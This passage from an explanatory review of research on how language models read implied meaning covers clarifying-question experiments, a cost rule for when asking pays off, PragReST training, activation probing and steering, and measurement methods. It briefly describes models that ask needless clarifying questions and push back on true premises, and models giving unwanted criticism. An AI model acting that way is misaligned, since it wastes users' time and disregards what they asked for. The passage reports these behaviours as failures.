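| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

The last builder would have to know from the start which speaker to trust, so a real builder could expect slightly less than 340. None of the models came close. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, even though its confidence had fallen the most in the first experiment. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, whoever was speaking. Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia.

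Bila and colleagues conclude that the models can tell when a speaker is unreliable but don't act on it. GPT-5.1 reported doubt in its confidence ratings but didn't ask about the gaps in the instructions. It is unlikely to have missed them, since the models asked about almost every gap in a trial run where questions were free. But the confidence ratings came from separate sessions in which the model had to say how sure it was after each structure, and being asked may have caused some of the doubt.

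Gemini had the missing detail for almost every instruction and still got 14 per cent of the structures wrong, so it must have made most of its mistakes while building. Because of those mistakes and the points it lost by asking questions, it scored lower than GPT-5.1, which guessed instead of asking.

People who did the first task could also type questions, although they got no answers and lost no points for asking. The half who asked at least one question did so for 37 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 28 per cent of Pia's, while Claude did so for 48 and 43 per cent. Bila and colleagues take this as a sign that people were sensitive to the speaker in a way the models were not. But the gap between people and Claude is uncertain because the published totals imply that each model played only four sessions of the second experiment.

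All three models date from 2025. The researchers picked them partly because their confidence fell when an instruction was incomplete. Two others, Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1, built about as accurately in the trial run but were always fully confident, so the results may make models of that period look better than they were.

### When a question is worth its cost

The reasoning behind the 75 per cent threshold applies to any request. Asking is better than acting on the best guess when

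chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

The cost of a wrong guess is the whole difference between guessing right and guessing wrong, which in the block game is 20 points. Dividing the cost of asking by this figure gives the chance of error above which a question pays. The figures below for the report with the faulty headings are invented:

| Situation | Cost of a wrong guess | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of error is above |
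|---|---|---|---|
| Block game | 20 points | 5 points | 25% |
| Draft report, user at the keyboard | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 50% |
| Report about to go to the printer | 5 hours | 1 minute | 0.3% |
| Draft report, user away until morning | 2 minutes | 10 hours | Never |

The last three rows contain the same request, with the same possible readings, but the model should ask in one case and act in another. No fixed preference for the wording or the intention would be right in all three.

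The developers' advice mostly follows this pattern. A sample prompt for GPT-5.5 tells it to ask only when missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". Anthropic suggests that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 check with the user only when different readings would lead to materially different work. A sample prompt for GPT-6.2 tells the model to stop before irreversible or destructive actions, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

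For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also provides an instruction for long tasks that run unattended. It tells the model that the user isn't watching and that asking a question will hold up the work. This corresponds to the last row of the table. Anthropic warns that the instruction may make the model less likely to ask about genuinely ambiguous requests.

Developers can also make both asking and guessing wrong less disruptive. OpenAI offers a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, so asking no longer means losing a night's work. If the model states its assumption, the user can correct a wrong guess early. For ambiguous programming tasks, Anthropic similarly recommends that Fable 5.1 follow the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support, say what it assumed, and report anything else it noticed as a suggestion.

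These rules work only if the model detects that it might be wrong. A model that tells a user to walk to the car wash has missed that the user needs to bring the car, so nothing prompts it to ask a clarifying question. A model that treats every request as unclear asks too many questions, which waste the time of users who were already clear, as does needless pushback on true premises.

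## Why a model might stay literal, and what changes it

A chatbot that corrects only the heading on page one may have missed what the user wanted, or it may have been trained to do no more than the words say. Researchers have suggested four main explanations for literal answers. Each makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

| Explanation | Premises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
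| Text is not enough | Grasping what speakers imply takes experience of the world and of other speakers. Models learn only from text. So when literal and implied meanings compete, models choose the literal one. | Models improve through text alone, or often err by over-reading |
| Later training favours literal answers | Base models pick up implied meanings from human writing. Later training rewards obedience and caution. So it makes models more literal. | Trained models interpret speakers better than the base models they came from |
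| A surface cue wins | The model has the information it needs. A conspicuous word, a number or a habit settles the reply instead. | Testers find no trace of the information, or the reply stays the same without the cue |
| The test creates the result | The wording, answer options or scoring favour a literal answer. The same model would respond to the intended meaning in ordinary use. | The same mistakes appear in several formats and in ordinary use |

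More than one can be right, since different mistakes may have different causes.

### What text alone can teach

Morosi and colleagues attribute models' literal readings to learning from text alone, although they allow that models can pick up some patterns in how people imply things.

The most questionable premise is that experience is necessary. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) describes Reto Gubelmann's opposing argument that an utterance's meaning depends on the norms of a community of speakers, and that these norms leave traces in writing. Stories and transcripts contain many indirect refusals, followed by the reactions of people who understood them. A model predicting Esther's reply to "I have to work" will do better if it has learnt that Juan is refusing.

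Base models provide the cleanest test because they haven't been trained on good responses or people's preferences. Ruis and colleagues found that early base models did little better than guessing at yes-or-no exchanges like this one. Yu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025). Three OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-3. A Qwen3 base model with only 0.6 billion parameters also beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, scoring 63.8 per cent. The exchanges had been public for years, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

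Adding a short summary of a linguistic theory to the prompt can also help. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested this in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, with the same stories as Hu and colleagues. One summary covered Grice's maxims, and the other covered relevance theory, which holds that a remark is more relevant the more it affects the hearer's thoughts and the less effort it takes to process.

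The summary of Grice's theory raised accuracy in every model by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with ordinary prompts that included "think step by step". Just naming a theory raised larger models' accuracy by about 1 to 3 points, so they must already have learnt something useful about it. But Sato and colleagues chose questions that depend on non-literal meaning, so the summaries may have helped partly by making models less likely to choose the literal options.

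These results rule out a strict version of the explanation, in which text can't teach implied meaning at all, but experience might still make the ability more reliable. The explanation also predicts literal errors, whereas the eight models that always read "if" as "only if" made the opposite kind. None of this shows that models reason as people do, since people understood indirect refusals long before Grice explained them.

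### What later training changes

Yu and colleagues also compared models after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. If later training makes models more literal, they should get worse at understanding what speakers mean with each stage.

The researchers' dataset, AltPrag, has 650 short dialogues, each with two possible replies that mean much the same but have a different effect. In one, a colleague asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" Both replies mean yes. The first is a candid admission that the speaker has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and the second is a playful "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intended and why someone might prefer one reply to the other.

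GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and reference explanations, and three annotators approved about half of them. GPT-4.1 then marked the models' explanations out of 10 by comparing them with the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while models that had completed all three stages generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also chose the better of two explanations from successive stages:

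| Model | Chose instruction-tuned over base | Chose preference-optimised over instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

The later stage scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. GPT-4.1's scores may exaggerate the improvement, because later training also makes explanations better organised, and another OpenAI model wrote the references. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but they could have favoured the same style. One organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, did the later training for all six models.

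Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that later training generally makes models literal. They don't rule out that effect for requests, because explaining an implied meaning when asked is different from acting on it unprompted. OpenAI has reported that it trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally. Later training can apparently make a model more or less literal, depending on what it rewards.

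### Asking what else the speaker could have said

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less literal. Their method teaches a model to interpret a remark by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. They call this counterfactual reasoning.

In one of their test questions, for example, Paul is late for an interview. While cleaning his shoes, he tells his wife, "I want to wear that blue shirt, but it is very creased." If he had only wanted to comment on the shirt, he could have said that it was creased. But he also says he wants to wear it, and he is busy with his shoes, so he is probably asking her to iron it.

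PragReST uses no human-labelled examples and no stronger model as a teacher. For Qwen3-14B, the steps were:

1. The model wrote 6,000 questions by combining 1,000 everyday topics with six kinds of pragmatic inference. Each question came with a situation and a short answer.
2. An unmodified copy of the model judged whether each question was sound and required an implied meaning. The researchers scored each one as P("yes") − P("no") and kept the better half.
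3. The model answered the 3,000 remaining questions with the help of a script. It told the model to consider what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The researchers kept 2,816 answers that the copy judged correct with a score above 0.8.
4. They fine-tuned the model on nearly all of these answers, including the reasoning, but removed the script from the prompts. The model therefore had to learn to reason this way without being told to.
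5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight new answers to each question, and the copy judged them. Questions that the model had already answered correctly eight times out of eight were left out, since they had nothing to teach it.

In the last step, a correct answer earns 2 points and a properly formatted one earns up to 1. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

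advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

Suppose all eight answers have the right format but only two are correct. The correct ones earn 3 points and the others 1, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

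Park and colleagues tested the trained model on Hu and colleagues' stories, Ruis and colleagues' yes-or-no exchanges, AltPrag, and questions about metonymy, in which a word stands for something associated with it (such as "blue jacket" for a sailor). As a control, they trained another copy the same way, but with a script that only told it to consider the context and the implied meaning.

| Qwen3-14B | Stories | Yes-or-no exchanges | Metonymy | AltPrag (out of 10) |
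|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 7.78 |
| Control | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% | 8.07 |
| PragReST | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 8.14 |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% | – |

PragReST gained 5.5 percentage points on average over the first three tests, which brought the model roughly level with people. Three other models gained between 5.3 and 6.7 points. The two Qwen models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed little.

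The control gained 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual reasoning may not account for all of the other 2.5 points either. Over three repeated runs, PragReST's average lead over the control's published scores was only about 1.9 points, mostly from metonymy. The story test is also small, with 169 questions judging by its percentages, so the rise from 81.7 to 85.8 per cent is seven more correct answers.

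After training, a smaller share of the model's mistakes on the stories were literal. Errors that GPT-4.1-mini classed as literal fell from 30 to 15, and errors that missed the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22, while total errors fell by only about a quarter. Unsupported inferences did not become less common. The tests also mostly reward finding an implied meaning, so they can't show whether the trained model would read one into a remark meant literally.

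The training also did little to help the model with conversations in which the speakers aren't cooperating. The researchers compared the model's judgements with people's on which answers in courtroom cross-examinations harmed the witness's side. The correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.06, well within the variation between runs.

The model wrote its own questions and a copy of it marked the answers, so the training gave it no new information about people or the world. The marking was imperfect (the copy agreed with people on 80 of 100 sample answers), but the model probably learnt to use the information it already had more consistently. The training's effect is easier to explain if the model already had the relevant knowledge than if text had failed to teach it.

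### Looking for the intention inside the model

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for unused knowledge in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In the test messages, people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The opening shows whether they want recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt"), and the rest of the message is the same either way.

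Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two purposes using the model's activations just before it replied. The probe learnt from seven pairs of openings and was tested on messages with an eighth. It was right every time in all six models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A classifier that used only the words in the messages scored 48 per cent. The probe also scored 99 per cent on two base models, so later training had not created the distinction.

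Another version only implied the purpose, for example by describing the object as a birthday present for the sender's mother or something for a portfolio. The probe still scored 87 to 95 per cent, though the words alone were enough to score 65 per cent.

Three of the models nevertheless often gave feedback to people who wanted recognition. For one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon compared several remedies:

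| What Kwon changed | Replies without unwanted feedback |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Told the model to consider what the person was looking for | 45% |
| Told the model what the person wanted | 93% |
| Shifted the activations towards "recognition" | 98% |
| Told the model and shifted the activations | 100% |

The vague hint made the results worse, and Kwon suggests that the model treated it as permission to help. Three raters, including Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from the altered model. They found that shifting the activations produced a similar improvement, from 71 to 100 per cent.

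Kwon concludes that models usually infer what the sender meant but don't always act on it. There is good evidence that the information is present, but Kwon goes too far in saying it is "discarded". The three models gave feedback to 35 to 43 per cent of people who wanted recognition and 68 to 80 per cent of those who wanted criticism, so their replies partly reflected what people wanted.

Unwanted feedback isn't a literal reading either, because nothing in the message asks for it. It looks more like an assistant's habit of offering help, which the model may have learned in later training. Kwon did not compare the replies of base models, which could have shown whether the habit came from that training.

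A probe also shows only that a classifier can extract a distinction, not that the model uses it. Shifting the activations is stronger evidence because it changes the replies, but the method was crude. In the two Qwen models, it also cut the rate of feedback to people who had asked for criticism from about 80 per cent to about 10. In another test, on whether people wanted support or solutions, random shifts worked about as well as the one Kwon derived from the activations.

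Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, used a similar technique on words like "some". In four models, the activations for "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" were usually closer to those for the same sentence with "all" than with "not all". Shifting them towards "not all" reversed this, as expected, because Cho calculated the shift from the difference between those two sentences. The models did not answer any questions, so the study can't show how they would have interpreted "some".

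The idea that a surface cue outweighs other information has the best support for particular mistakes. It fits the car wash question, where changing only the distance changed the models' preferences and a template that made Claude write down the goal corrected most of its answers. But the cue doesn't always favour a literal reading, as the unwanted feedback shows.

### Why probabilities and answers can disagree

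Part of the trouble may lie in how researchers find out what a model has learnt. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate this with the words "The keys to the cabinet". To see whether a model has learnt that the next verb should be plural, a tester can calculate

log P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") − log P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet"),

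which is positive if the model prefers the correct verb. Or the tester can quote the words and ask which word is most likely to come next. The answer to the question also depends on the model's probabilities, but these now follow a different text. To answer well, the model must understand the question and report on the sentence instead of simply continuing it. It can succeed at one task and fail at the other.

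Hu and Levy tested six models, the most advanced being versions of GPT-3.5, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Comparing the models' probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking them questions. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like plain word prediction. They concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They compared the probabilities to a person's competence in a language, and the answers to performance, which can fall short of competence.

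The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this comparison. People can correct a slip given more time, but a model computes its probabilities the same way every time, so Katzir attributes its failures to a lack of competence. Hu and Levy point out that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. This is a good reply, since neither one changes the trained model.

A model's probabilities don't always reveal more than its answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared sentence probabilities with direct questions on 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters. Both methods were accurate on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when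 the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked.

Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of this, so a model's answer about a sentence does not reliably show the probabilities the model gives that sentence.

A model might give "which means no" the higher probability after the exchange about gloves, but answer "yes" when asked what the speaker meant. The probability suggests that the model has learnt some connection between gloves and "no", as Llama 2's probabilities did for the puzzle texts. That connection may only be an association between words, like the one between "parking ticket" and "brake". The answer shows what a user would get. Neither result alone is enough to tell whether the model understood the exchange.

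Scoring can also affect the result. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers about conditionals into true, false and undetermined, but they describe sorting the models' answers only into true and false, so it is unclear how they recorded the literal answer, "can't tell". Test formats can't explain every mistake, though, because ordinary chatbots got the car wash question wrong without any answer options or scoring.

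### Should people set the standard?

Nearly all these studies treat human interpretation as the goal. Gvoždiak objects that Grice's theory relies on assumptions about human speakers that do not suit a system built to predict text. Gvoždiak considers probabilistic theories such as the Rational Speech Acts model a better match because they treat interpretation as an optimisation problem.

The objection is also that researchers who treat a model as a substitute for a person concentrate on how human it seems and pay less attention to how people change their behaviour around it. Gvoždiak calls it "context frustration" when users supply more and more context while the understanding of that context collapses. The users then have to create the conditions for being understood, both for the model and for themselves.

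The human standard is hard to abandon mainly because the users are human. Whether the maker of the birdhouse wanted feedback depends on the maker, regardless of how the model works internally. The Rational Speech Acts model also relies on this standard, because it interprets words by reasoning about a speaker's goals, and Tsvilodub and colleagues judged its results by how well they matched people's interpretations.

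Gvoždiak's criticism is more convincing when the standard is an average of human answers. Only 57 per cent of people concluded that there was pizza in the oven whether or not John was hungry. If Mary mentioned the pizza because it was there, a model that always concluded it was there would differ from the human average but still be right about what she meant.
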